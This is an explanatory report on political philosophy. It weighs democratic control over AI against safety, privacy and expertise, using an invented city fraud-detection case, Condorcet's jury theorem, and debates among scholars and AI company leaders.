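# Trade-offs between democratic control over AI and other values in AI governance

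## What democratic control of AI means, and what it means for it to yield

Democratic control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that the people subject to decisions about AI can make and revise those decisions, directly or through accountable representatives. These decisions range from whether a parliament should license the largest models to how a city office uses software to sort benefit claims. In practice, a few decision-makers still make most of the consequential design choices, as Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026).

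Many people object to that arrangement. Most of them also think democratic control should yield to safety, privacy or expert judgement in some decisions about AI, even when the public or its representatives would choose differently. Whether these two beliefs are consistent depends on the arguments for each and on the meanings of "democratic" and "yield", which can each be understood in several ways.

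Public participation is narrower than democratic control. It is the direct involvement of ordinary people in a decision, for example through a vote, a consultation or a citizens' assembly (a group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate). According to Krouse's *Polyarchy & Participation* (1982), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued in the 1950s that democracies can work with fairly little participation, because leaders who compete for votes have to respond to people who do not lead. Dahl's critics called this a theory of rule by elites. The distinction still holds, because a parliament can control AI without consulting anyone between elections, and a company can consult thousands of people and then do as it likes.

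### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

The phrase "democratising AI" often has little to do with control. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found four aims behind AI companies' use of the phrase. Democratising use means making AI tools easier for a wide range of people to get and use, as when Microsoft promised to make AI "accessible to all". Democratising development means helping more people to build AI. Companies publish models, lend computing power or pay for training, and more than a thousand volunteers spent a year building the language model BLOOM. Democratising profits means sharing the money that AI companies make. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI firms would bind themselves to give away a meaningful share of their profits in any year when those profits exceed, say, 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means spreading influence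 over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be built, used and shared.

Researchers who write about "democratizing" AI mostly mean making it easier to access. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examined 506 conference papers that used words like "democracy" as part of their argument. In the 213 that discussed democratization, the word usually meant cheaper or easier access to technology. Three quarters of these papers gave no goal for democratization, and 59% did not mention what would bring it about. Usage seems to have changed little since, as *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) finds that the word still means broad access, chiefly for businesses. In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (2024), the philosopher Ting-an Lin warns of "democracy washing", in which such a loose label shields a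 practice from scrutiny. Lin sets aside the use of AI to strengthen democracy as a system of government, which is a different subject with a similar name.

Widening access to AI can conflict with democratic governance of it. Seger and colleagues give the example of a public that prefers to restrict certain kinds of AI system. If its preference prevails, governance becomes more democratic, but use and development become less so because fewer people may run the systems or build on them. A public might want to restrict a drug-discovery tool, for example, because few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, and others could use it to find new toxins. A licensing rule could limit the tool to named researchers and still make the resulting medicines available to anyone in need. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues,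 gives examples from older technologies: a 1950s children's science kit that contained uranium, and the 3-D printers that now let people make guns at home. Both widened access without giving the public a say in whether that was a good idea.

Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence over wide access, since the value of access depends on the interests and values of the people who will live with it. A supporter of open models could object that access itself guards against concentrated power. Emad Mostaque made roughly that argument as head of Stability AI, when he defended publishing its models as an alternative to control by "a centralised, unelected entity". Seger and colleagues reply that this leaves open who should make such a weighty decision. Democratic control also includes the power to revise a decision, but open weights (publishing a model's learned parameters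 so that anyone can download, run and alter it) are very hard to take back. When Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers in 2023, somebody leaked them to the public about a week later, and no vote could have retrieved them.

The rest of this report is about trade-offs in governance. A democratic public may choose wider access to AI, but that access is not itself democratic control.

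### What the public might control

A legislature can control the laws developers work under. The public, or a body acting for it, can control the values developers train into a model, such as what the model refuses to do and how it treats contested moral questions. It can control how public bodies use AI systems, which matters most to the people who depend on those bodies. It can also control who may use a model, on what terms, and whether anyone may download the weights.

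Each of these involves several smaller choices. Bachmann and colleagues identify collective decisions that people could make at nearly every step of building an AI system: whether to build it for a given purpose, which data to collect, how to settle disagreements among the people who label the data, what the training should reward, and what standard the system must meet before deployment. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that people must also be able to raise problems collectively once a system is running.

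*AI Narrative Breakdown* calls the hope of democratic control over the largest models illusory because of the technical, organisational and energy demands of building them. It likens such AI to nuclear power, which only powerful central bodies can run. This is a fair objection to the idea that self-organised communities might build and operate such systems, but a weaker objection to control by law, since legislatures regulate nuclear power stations without running them.

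Control also comes in degrees. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, define a democratic process by "a kind of equality among the participants" at an essential stage of it, and then ask how much power an authority such as a company has handed to processes of that sort. Their scale runs from level 0, where the authority decides alone, to level 5:

- At level 1 the public's conclusions inform the authority, which also chose the question.
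- At level 2 the process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand.
- At level 3 the result binds.
- At level 4 a binding process starts automatically when some condition arises, such as the planned release of a new model.
- At level 5 the democratic system also decides when and how to use such processes.

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a model to follow. The company merged and lightly reworded the results, trained a research model on them and later used one clause in a deployed model. Ovadya and colleagues say this arguably reaches level 1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 in its rulings on individual posts, but it was not designed to represent the public, which shows that a company can give up power without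 the public gaining it.

Democratic control depends as much on who chooses the questions as on who answers them. According to Landauer's *Demos (a)kurios?* (2023), ancient Greek democrats and their elite critics agreed that democracy requires both citizens who can decide matters and widely shared power to set the agenda. By that measure, a public that may only answer a company's questions has rather little control, even if the company follows its answers faithfully.

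### Absolute and pro tanto value

The claim that the public ought to control some decision about AI can be understood in two ways. On an absolute view, nothing could justify taking the decision away from the public, not even greater safety or superior knowledge. On a weaker view, the claim gives a pro tanto reason for public control, which always counts for something but can be outweighed by other reasons. Even when it is outweighed, something of value is lost by bypassing the public, so whoever does so should go no further than necessary and owes the public an explanation.

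Whether democratic control has weight of this kind depends on why it is valuable, as a puzzle in Dahl's later work shows. Dahl came to judge arrangements of authority by how well they serve people's personal choices, how far they draw on competence, and how much time and effort they save. He also wanted workers to take part in running their firms, even if productivity fell modestly as a result. Krouse argues that these views make sense together only if taking part is also good in itself, or good for the people who do it. If participation were only a means of getting people what they want, it would take more of their time and get them less.

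Krouse writes about participation, but the argument also applies to control. Someone who values democratic control only instrumentally, for its results, has no reason to favour it where experts would clearly produce better results overall. In that case the democratic claim lapses rather than being outweighed. Someone who also values control for its own sake will see a loss in letting experts decide, though possibly one worth accepting.

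### Outweighed, barred or delegated

Democratic control yields when another value rightly determines the outcome of a decision or who makes it. This covers three different situations, and an argument that works for one may fail for the others.

Another value may outweigh democratic control in a particular case. A city's rules might require a public hearing before anyone withdraws an AI service. If a technician finds the city's chatbot giving out residents' home addresses, switching it off at once breaks the procedure set by the public's representatives, but is surely right. A trivial fault would not justify acting before the hearing. Even after a justified shutdown, the hearing should still take place the following week.

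A right may bar the public from deciding something at all. Suppose that 80% of a city's voters choose, in a fair referendum, to publish the medical records of everyone who claims disability benefit. Someone who believes in a right to medical privacy would say that no majority, however large, is entitled to make that choice. Some rights give way in emergencies, so it is not always clear whether a right rules out a decision or only weighs heavily against it. Rights may also be part of democracy rather than an outside limit on it. Ovadya and colleagues note that ideas of democracy often include human rights and the rule of law, and on that broader view a court that annuls the referendum is upholding democracy.

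Delegation means handing a decision to a body that the democratic process created, instructs and can recall. A parliament that knows little about testing AI models may set up a safety regulator, specify what it must protect, and leave the choice of tests to its engineers. Political scientists call such bodies non-majoritarian. *Non majoritarian Institutions and Representation* defines them as institutions that exercise public authority without being headed by an elected politician or directly controlled by elected representatives. The engineers' judgement prevails from day to day, so democratic control seems to have given way to expertise.

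A parliament that delegates decisions to a regulator may have lost no control, because it has decided what it cared about, the regulator's purpose, and can still rewrite the mandate or abolish the regulator. Similarly, a shopkeeper who hires an accountant keeps control of the shop's money as long as the shopkeeper can read the accounts and dismiss the accountant. Control depends on those two conditions, and real agencies satisfy them unevenly. Paul Tucker, a former central banker, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that voters "cannot vote out our unelected governors" and that courts cannot cure the resulting deficit. He asks legislators to examine how insulated each agency is from day-to-day politics, for instance by its officials' job security. If a parliament could no longer change the regulator's mandate in practice, or never learned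 what the regulator did, it would have lost control.

Delegation to experts also differs from epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, in which authority rests on knowledge rather than public authorisation. The same engineers might choose the same tests under either arrangement, but their legitimacy, the moral right to make decisions that bind others, would have a different source. *Non majoritarian Institutions and Representation* traces the legitimacy of unelected bodies to expert decision-making at arm's length from politicians, which sounds close to epistocracy. On the delegation view, the engineers' authority comes from parliament's decision to choose them, and their expertise is only the reason for that decision.

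### A city looks for welfare fraud

These distinctions are easier to test on an invented case. A city pays benefits to 60,000 households and has too few investigators to check them all. It is considering a system that scores each claim by its resemblance to past fraud cases and sends the high-scoring claims to an investigator, who writes to the household and may suspend its payments. Suppose 2% of the households, or 1,200, are cheating. Someone must be responsible for each of four decisions.

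One choice is the system's purpose. The city could want to recover money, deter cheating, or find people who claim less than they are due as well. It could also decide not to have a system. The elected council seems the natural body to choose, though most of its voters claim no benefits and will never be investigated. Bachmann and colleagues point out that people may deserve different consideration when a system affects them to different degrees, which giving everyone an equal vote would rule out.

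Someone must also decide what rate of false accusations to tolerate. Suppose that at a low threshold the system flags 900 of the 1,200 cheats, along with 5% of the 58,800 honest households, which is 2,940. At a higher threshold it flags 600 cheats and 1% of the honest households, or 588. The lower threshold catches 300 more cheats but accuses 2,352 more honest households, nearly eight for each extra cheat. A statistician can work out these figures but has no special standing to decide whether eight is too many. The council might decide, or an assembly that includes claimants. A household that loses its rent money through an error might object that some rates are unacceptable whatever a majority thinks.

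If the city publishes its exact detection rules, cheats can adapt, but if it keeps them secret, honest claimants cannot easily contest a score and voters cannot judge the system. The council could leave the rules to its fraud specialists and have an independent auditor inspect the rules in private. That might count as delegation, provided the council learns enough from the auditor to change course.

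The decision to give the system access to citizens' files may belong to yet another party. The system would probably catch more fraud if it could read tax, school and medical records, and the council may be willing to open them. The rights people hold against their own representatives determine whether the council is entitled to do so, or whether the decision belongs to a court, a privacy regulator or each person concerned.

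Ovadya and colleagues suggest that the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision burdens third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. All four of the city's decisions plausibly meet these conditions, so we cannot use the conditions alone to tell which, if any, should go to a non-democratic process.

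Somebody must also decide who makes each decision, and a city can settle this second-order question without noticing. If the purchasing department signs a contract that lets the supplier set the threshold and keep the rules confidential, it has settled two of the four questions before the council has discussed any of them. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to decide how much weight each group's preferences should carry, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that technical arguments cannot override collective input. But a claimant who believes the right to privacy bars the city from opening medical files may not want any council, however well advised, to decide whether that right exists.

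## The case for putting democratic control first

People who put democratic control first believe that those who must live with a decision have a claim to make it, and that this claim should usually, or even always, outweigh other values, such as safety, privacy and expertise, when they conflict. They rarely deny that these other values matter. They start from the observation that AI systems settle political questions, often while the people who build or buy them think they are making technical choices.

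Bogiatzis-Gibbons's *Beyond Individual Accountability* takes two ideas from the political theorist Langdon Winner. A technology is incidentally political if its design settles a dispute within a community. For example, an error-prone automated benefits system can advance austerity because claimants find its decisions hard to appeal. A technology is inherently political if it favours a particular social order and thrives in it. Large language models, for instance, suit a market of a few big firms because they need enormous computing power. Such effects can outlast the system. After Kentucky withdrew a faulty fraud detector, social work there remained automated and less skilled than before.

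Bogiatzis-Gibbons derives two standards from this. "Weak" democratic control covers only the state's own AI. It requires that the public know about this AI, that its use rest on laws voters can influence through fair elections, and that a body independent of the executive supervise it. "Strong" control extends to all AI, including whether to allow it at all in an area such as child protection. Libertarians will object that this violates the rights of the systems' owners. Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers that the owners seldom made these systems alone, since many contain open-source code, grew out of publicly funded research or learned from unjustly acquired data. This weakens an owner's claim to sole control. Showing that public control should also come before safety or expertise requires an account of what people lose when others decide for them.

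### Voice, benevolence and domination

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) base their case for democratizing AI on the relationship between the people who make decisions and the people affected by them. Their case does not depend on democratization producing better AI.

Their argument starts with research on how people judge procedures. Studies going back to the 1970s found that people were more satisfied with a result when they thought the process was fair, whether or not the result favoured them. They cared about voice, a chance to be heard during the process or afterwards. They also cared about benevolence, whether decision-makers were willing to consider their needs and to show that they were doing so. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who study courts, explain that a judge who listens to people conveys that they have standing in the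 community, which supports their self-respect.

Wielinga and Buijsman cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make participants think it was fairer, but letting them try out and discuss other divisions did, even though 80% of the groups then kept the original division. Wielinga and Buijsman attribute the increase in perceived fairness to voice and benevolence, but grant that participants may have just discovered that the original division was the best one.

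People can also feel fairly treated when they are not. A company could hold courteous hearings that leave everyone feeling heard, then ignore what they said. To explain why that would be wrong, Wielinga and Buijsman turn to the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young argued that a just society lets people develop and express themselves and take part in determining their actions and the conditions of their actions. She called the institutional obstacle to self-development "oppression" and the obstacle to self-determination "domination". People live under domination when others can set the conditions of their action "without reciprocation".

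Search engines and social media feeds shape what millions of people see and do, and few can avoid them. Government systems that look for fraud or profile job-seekers affect fewer people, but they are coercive. In Dutch municipalities, civil servants often introduce such systems without any policy choice by elected politicians. On this argument, the people these systems affect are dominated in Young's sense, because they have no control over those who have power over them. The proposed remedy is to give them that control, since Young regards "thorough social and political democracy" as the opposite of domination.

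An election alone may not achieve this. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a system does not dominate people if their elected government ordered it, but they argue that it can still oppress those whose perspective nobody heard. Laws also leave much undecided. If a law permitted only generative AI that watermarks its output, the public would not have decided that translators may lose their jobs to watermarked systems. These points are a reply to Himmelreich's claim in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) that new forms of democratic governance for AI are redundant. Wielinga and Buijsman want representation for everyone a system affects, especially oppressed groups, and they want decision-makers to give those representatives' views due weight.

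On this account, including people in a decision matters even when it does not change the outcome. Suppose the city in the earlier example asks claimants how many false accusations are acceptable, seriously considers their answers, and then adopts the threshold its statisticians had already recommended, so that the same households receive the same letters. Wielinga and Buijsman would still say that the city had treated its claimants more justly than if it had not asked, because the claimants had a part in setting a condition of their own lives.

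Inclusion can also harm the people it is meant to help. Institutions may use a marginalised group's knowledge to improve a product and give nothing back, which Wielinga and Buijsman call epistemic exploitation. They suggest paying participants and involving them more in governing AI than in designing it, because governance gives them control, whereas design mostly uses their labour. Some benefit claimants cannot take part in this way because they are unable to work, so other people will have to represent their interests.

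The argument's scope depends on how much influence counts as domination. Wielinga and Buijsman call this a "somewhat open question" and assume that domination doesn't require total control. If the threshold is very low, even a supermarket that rearranges its shelves dominates its customers. If it is high, the argument covers welfare systems and perhaps the largest platforms, but not the average chatbot. They also concede that trade-offs will arise, and claim only that procedural justice "can sometimes trump an optimal outcome". Other considerations can therefore outweigh the reason for inclusion, but it remains a reason even if experts are proven to make better decisions.

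### Whether an AI's values coerce its users

Another argument for putting democratic control first concerns the values that developers train into AI models. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling warned in 2025 that aligning AI with a given moral scheme "may lead to unjust value imposition or even domination". In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), Steingrüber and Baum ask what someone would have to prove to turn this warning into a case for democracy.

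The warning is persuasive because reasonable people disagree about what is right, and about whether there is a single right answer. A developer therefore cannot confidently justify a model's refusals by appealing to moral truth and needs another justification. A fair vote or deliberation among the people the model affects might provide one. Steingrüber and Baum contrast this approach with epistocratic ones, which take a model's values from moral theories or experts in ethics.

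One of their examples is a personal AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. The assistant does not order its owner to become a vegetarian. It just does not place the order, much as a self-driving car with a speed cap makes the passenger go slower without commanding anything. Steingrüber and Baum therefore think that the problem is mainly coercion, a restriction on people's freedom to act as they wish. If anyone is the coercer here, it is whoever chose the assistant's values. To argue from this to democracy over rule by experts, one must establish four propositions:

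- An AI's values can coerce the people who use it.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic process could justify it.
- Experts could not prevent unjustified coercion by their own means.

Whether the assistant coerces anyone depends on the alternatives. A shopper who can easily buy meat in person, or through another assistant, is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket happens to be vegan. If the assistant became the standard way to shop, and doing without it took a lot of time or money, it would coerce shoppers into following its values. Steingrüber and Baum infer that a choice among differently aligned AIs would remove the coercion, and therefore much of this argument for democracy.

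This is a strong reply for consumer products, where choice may even be better than a vote. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley distinguishes a pluralist idea of democracy, which serves people with very different beliefs about the good life, from a homogenizing one. He fears that a popular complaint about undemocratic AI leads to the homogenizing kind. A binding vote on whether assistants may buy meat would impose the winners' values on everyone. If several assistants were on sale, vegetarians and meat-eaters could each choose one that fit their values.

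The reply works less well for people who did not choose the system. A welfare claimant flagged by the city's fraud detector is not its user and cannot go to another welfare office. Having a choice of assistants also doesn't help if they all have the same values, and Steingrüber and Baum themselves want safeguards against AI systems that are "too uniformly aligned". A user's freedom to choose can also harm someone else, as when a stalker picks the one assistant that will track down a former partner.

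Where an AI's values do coerce people, the defender of democracy must show that the coercion is unjustified. One argument is that nobody can prove which values are correct, but a defender who is this uncertain about morality must explain why they are confident that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that people can be surer of some moral claims than of others, and that the wrongness of coercion may be one of the surer ones.

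Experts might also justify a choice of values without claiming certainty. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". Under this rule, a decision-maker scores each option under every moral view, weights each score by the probability that the view is true, and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that buying meat is a serious wrong, scored at −10, and a 70% chance that buying it is harmless but refusing to buy it is a minor wrong to the shopper, scored at −2. Buying scores −3 and refusing −1.4, so the assistant should refuse. If the developer put the chance of a serious wrong at only 10%, buying would score −1 and refusing −1.8, so the assistant should place the order. The answer depends on the developer's probabilities and scores, so a shopper who does not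 share them has much the same complaint as before.

A democratic process may also not be able to supply the missing justification, since its own rules need defending. When people's values differ widely, the ones they all accept may be too few to govern a model's behaviour, and whoever adds the rest is again imposing values. A majority vote would produce fuller rules but would bind those who lost. Defenders of democracy can answer that the losers had an equal say and can try to reverse the result, unlike people who dislike a company's rules. That difference is real, but it does little to help a small minority that loses every time, which is one reason Wielinga and Buijsman think majority voting is insufficient.

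Steingrüber and Baum point out that experts, too, could avoid coercing anyone if enough differently aligned AIs were available. But somebody has to keep those AIs available, perhaps by breaking up a monopoly or forbidding public services to rely on a single assistant, and these are normally tasks for legislatures and the regulators they create. Experts could then set each model's values without coercing its users only because democratic control of the market had protected the users' choice of models.

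In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Donahue argues that government by AI would deny peoples "the opportunity for collective moral achievement", even if the common objections to epistocracy do not apply to it. This argument does not depend on coercion. When citizens debate a cruel punishment and decide to abolish it, they achieve something they would not have achieved if wise rulers had abolished it for them. This seems right, but it is a reason against handing over most moral decisions, and a people could leave many technical decisions to others and still have plenty to achieve.

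### Whether majorities find better answers

All of these arguments could hold even if the public chose badly, but a defender of democratic control may add that the public chooses well. People may know their own interests better than ethicists do, and experts may have biases that harm groups they do not belong to. Steingrüber and Baum warn that anyone who makes this argument must account for votes in which people seem to have acted against their own interests, such as Brexit.

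A more ambitious claim is that large groups tend to find the correct answer. It usually rests on the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The theorem applies when voters choose independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

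If three voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 57% of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is about 84%, and with 1,001 it is above 99%. Individual mistakes largely cancel out, while the voters' shared slight lean towards the truth adds up. A slight lean towards error adds up too, so if each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and more voters make it worse.

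The theorem also requires the voters to judge independently. If all 101 take their opinion from the same newspaper, the chance that the majority is right falls from 84% to 55%, the same as for a single voter. According to Steingrüber and Baum, real votes almost never meet the theorem's conditions. Versions with weaker conditions exist, but a defender of democracy would have to show that those conditions hold for the particular decision about AI.

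The theorem also applies to experts. A panel of 11 experts who judge independently and are each right 70% of the time will reach the correct majority about 92% of the time, more often than the 101 voters. A larger public could do better than the panel, but only if its members were independent and better than chance.

Finally, the theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a cheaper fraud detector would flag more honest households is such a question, but a statistician will probably answer it more reliably than a randomly chosen voter. There may be no correct answer to whether eight false accusations are too many for each extra cheat caught, and someone who cites deep moral disagreement to show that developers impose their values can hardly assume that there is one. The theorem therefore supports democratic control least on questions of value, where the rest of the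 democratic case is strongest.

A more modest argument compares democracy with its likely alternative. Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, concedes that democratic institutions are slow, vulnerable to misinformation and prone to ignore technical expertise, but maintains that control by corporate boards and tech elites is worse. On this view, many failures of democracy arise because newsrooms and activist groups lack the means to inform the public, and better support for these groups could repair them. One example is police software from the American company Palantir, which several German states use under bland names such as HessenData, with too little informed debate about whether citizens want it. Others object that public control of AI is impossible because a few firms already dominate its development, but Zimmermann replies that this fatalism is self-fulfilling.

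Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further and describe eight sceptical arguments as "traps" that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks, and conclude only that people should be cautious about dismissing it for bad reasons. Rebutting bad objections does not establish that democratic control comes first. The comparison with corporate boards does not establish it either, since an expert regulator that answers to parliament might do better than either a board or a direct vote.

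### Whether democratic control should never yield

On 25 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in absolute terms that democracy takes priority. Earlier that day, Mills (2026) had reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside the company thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. The article cited remarks by Amodei. In February 2026 he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in a 2024 essay he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

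Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a central authority might decide more efficiently but that this would not justify giving up self-determination.

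The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. However, he drew a distinction that reconciles some of them with the new statement. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes handing government to AI but thinks it is often desirable to let AI carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. A country that legally permits driverless cars and can withdraw that permission still governs itself. But distributing an economy's resources is much closer to governing than to completing a task.

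Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, raises the more basic objection that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such powerful AI at all, a decision companies have already made for everyone else. Lovely also quotes a February interview in which Amodei said that representative governments might have input into the document that sets out Claude's values, but added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow". This looks like trading democratic input for efficiency, which "never" rules out. Amodei could answer that postponing democratic input doesn't sacrifice it, or that a company's document about its own model is not an act of government. The second answer would be harder to defend if Claude became difficult to avoid, because the document could then coerce people who had no say in it.

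The arguments for democratic priority don't support a rule that democratic control should never give way to other values in decisions about AI. Wielinga and Buijsman expect procedural justice to outweigh other values only sometimes. The argument from coercion is weaker where people have good alternatives, and a majority that is right 84% of the time in the Condorcet example is still wrong 16% of the time. Self-determination also sometimes depends on security. If voters insisted on publishing a model and a small group used it to wreck the next election, the voters would lose the control they had been exercising.

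A narrower rule has better support, namely that a people should never permanently give up the power to choose who makes decisions. Doing so would leave every later generation under a power it could not influence, which is domination on Young's account. An ordinary delegation does not do this, because the public can undo it. An exception is conceivable, since a people facing certain destruction might reasonably choose to survive under a ruler it could not remove. Otherwise, the rule would let a parliament put AI systems in charge of allocating hospital beds, but would not let it stop a later parliament from repealing the arrangement.

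## The case that ordinary democratic institutions are enough

Most democracies already have a parliament, courts and regulators that can make and enforce rules about AI. Some people who want democratic control of AI think these bodies should provide it, and that extra layers of public participation would add little or do harm. The philosopher Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that the demand rests on weak grounds, and that broader participation would duplicate existing governance, take so many resources that it causes injustice, be morally short-sighted, and be the wrong response to the injustices that prompted the demand.

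None of these is an objection to democracy as such. Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of administrative and executive decisions. In the invented city looking for welfare fraud, this might mean requiring the purchasing department to bring every scoring system to the elected council and explain its choice, without convening any residents.

### When power needs democratic backing

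The objection about weak grounds starts from the price of participation. Taking part uses up time and money and may lead to less well-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. As Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reconstruct the argument, three features could supply one:

- coercive power over people
- a pervasive impact on their lives
- involving people in a system of cooperation

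A tax office is plausibly coercive because it can seize wages, has pervasive effects because its rules affect nearly everyone's finances, and involves cooperation because it makes people contribute to a common fund. Himmelreich argues that AI has none of these features by itself. It is coercive only in sectors that were already coercive, such as the courts and public administration. The pervasive effects that people attribute to AI come from the social structures around it, and AI does not draw people into cooperation or extend the cooperation they are already part of.

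Long before the city's benefits office had any software, for instance, it could suspend payments under laws that elected representatives had passed. The office's power over claimants needs democratic backing, and in Himmelreich's view a new scoring system does not create a need for more.

Maas and Moreno Inglés disagree. They argue that AI coerces people in a broad sense, even if no single system orders them to do anything, because medicine, finance and the courts have come to depend on it and people in digital societies cannot opt out. They also deny that a system's impact can be separated from society's, because designers build values into the system, such as a definition of fairness, and the system then reinforces those values in the institutions that use it.

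Their point about impact is persuasive. With the same legal powers, the city's office would flag either 588 or 2,940 honest households, depending on the threshold. Their point about coercion is less persuasive. Nobody can easily opt out of electricity either, and few people think residents should help design substations. If people cannot avoid a technology, some institution should be accountable for it, but that institution could be a legislature.

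Himmelreich's argument works best where an institution existed before it used AI. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that search engines and social networks are possible only because of their algorithms, so nobody can attribute their impact to an older institution. No parliament set up these platforms, and voters never authorised how they rank what people see. On Himmelreich's own terms, then, at least some AI seems to need democratic legitimation. It may not need participation, though, because a law on ranking, enforced by a regulator, could provide that legitimation.

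### What a law leaves open

Himmelreich argues that calls to democratize AI are redundant because they overlap with existing governance. For example, employment law already covers an employer whose hiring software discriminates against women, and a citizens' panel on hiring software would address many of the same issues.

Wielinga and Buijsman reply with their example of a watermarking law, which leaves open whether employers may replace translators with AI. They concede that, at least in principle, no further democratization is necessary where a democratically legitimate law explicitly allows or forbids something. Their objection concerns everything the law leaves open, and laws whose makers ignored the people affected.

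An incomplete law, as in this example, doesn't make the legislature inadequate. A parliament that leaves translators out of its AI law may have meant labour law to cover them, through its rules on dismissal and redundancy pay. If labour law doesn't help them, translators can campaign for an amendment. This answer is weaker when the legislature will act too late, because an amendment passed five years after the translation agencies have closed does little for the people who worked there.

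The European Union's AI Act shows how a legislature can mention participation without securing it. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, say that providers of AI systems should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant" and that organisations using high-risk systems "could" involve them. Maas and Moreno Inglés object that this leaves the choice to companies, which can exclude people at any moment or ignore what they say. They want the law to require an independent person, trained in including stakeholders, to join the design process. This person would suggest whom to consult and check how the developers used the answers, and participants could contest that use. The law would not list the groups to consult, because even hospitals in the same country work differently.

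This proposal is a partial concession to Himmelreich, since it depends on a parliament to pass the requirement and on public authorities to enforce it. But it also shows that participation need not duplicate a legislature's work. For example, a legislature could require hospitals to consult patients about diagnostic software, and the patients could then raise problems that no legislator had thought of.

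A deeper worry is that AI changes the institutions meant to control it. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* (Noorman and Swierstra, 2023) argues that democratic processes should also examine how technologies affect democratic governance. Voters learn about politics partly through feeds that AI systems rank, and the companies behind those systems can afford to lobby. Maas and Moreno Inglés cite a report that deals by the largest technology companies made up two thirds of the $27 billion that young AI firms raised in 2023. A parliament that depends on such companies for information and investment may not regulate them well.

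Any corporate influence on ordinary politics would also reach citizens' assemblies, because their members read the same social media feeds as other voters. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises small deliberative assemblies, or "mini-publics", for appealing to the "implausible notion that we can scrub power relations from democracy". If corporate power is distorting ordinary politics, limits on lobbying or market concentration would address it more directly than another assembly would.

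### Costs, blind spots and the wrong remedy

Himmelreich also worries that participation may leave out the most marginalised people, who "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" or the freedom to organise effectively. If they stay away, others will speak for them or over them, which Himmelreich thinks taints the process.

Asking residents to deliberate on every automated system would be expensive. Suppose a city runs 40 automated systems and brings together 50 residents for three days to discuss each one. This takes 6,000 days of residents' time. At €100 a day, the city would pay them €600,000, before hiring any rooms or experts. It could instead spend that money on caseworkers who check flagged claims by hand, which might help claimants more.

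Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is expensive but think that giving people real decision-making power is worth the expense. They would involve representative groups rather than everybody. Wielinga and Buijsman propose paying participants, which helps with money but doesn't give a single parent with two jobs the time to take part. They suggest that decision-makers get to know people who cannot take part and learn their views through informal conversations. Good local councillors already do this, so the suggestion supports Himmelreich's position at least as much as theirs.

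The charge of moral short-sightedness is that broad participation leads to popular oversights and creates moral problems of its own. An assembly of current claimants might, for example, accept a fraud detector that is harsh on first-time applicants, because none of its members will ever be a first-time applicant again. Elected bodies have blind spots too. Masley describes Christian nationalists who present themselves as the good majority and regard imposing their religion through the government as a form of democracy. They could impose it by winning ordinary elections. Any advantage elected bodies have is in correcting their mistakes, because a council still exists when first-time applicants start to complain, whereas an assembly has usually disbanded.

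Himmelreich's last objection is that participation is the wrong response to algorithmic injustice, in theory and in practice. People often call for democratizing AI because some systems discriminate in hiring or entrench stereotypes, but giving more people a say does not necessarily stop either. A majority may share the stereotype, and a rejected applicant might do better with a right to see how the software scored her and a court that can award damages.

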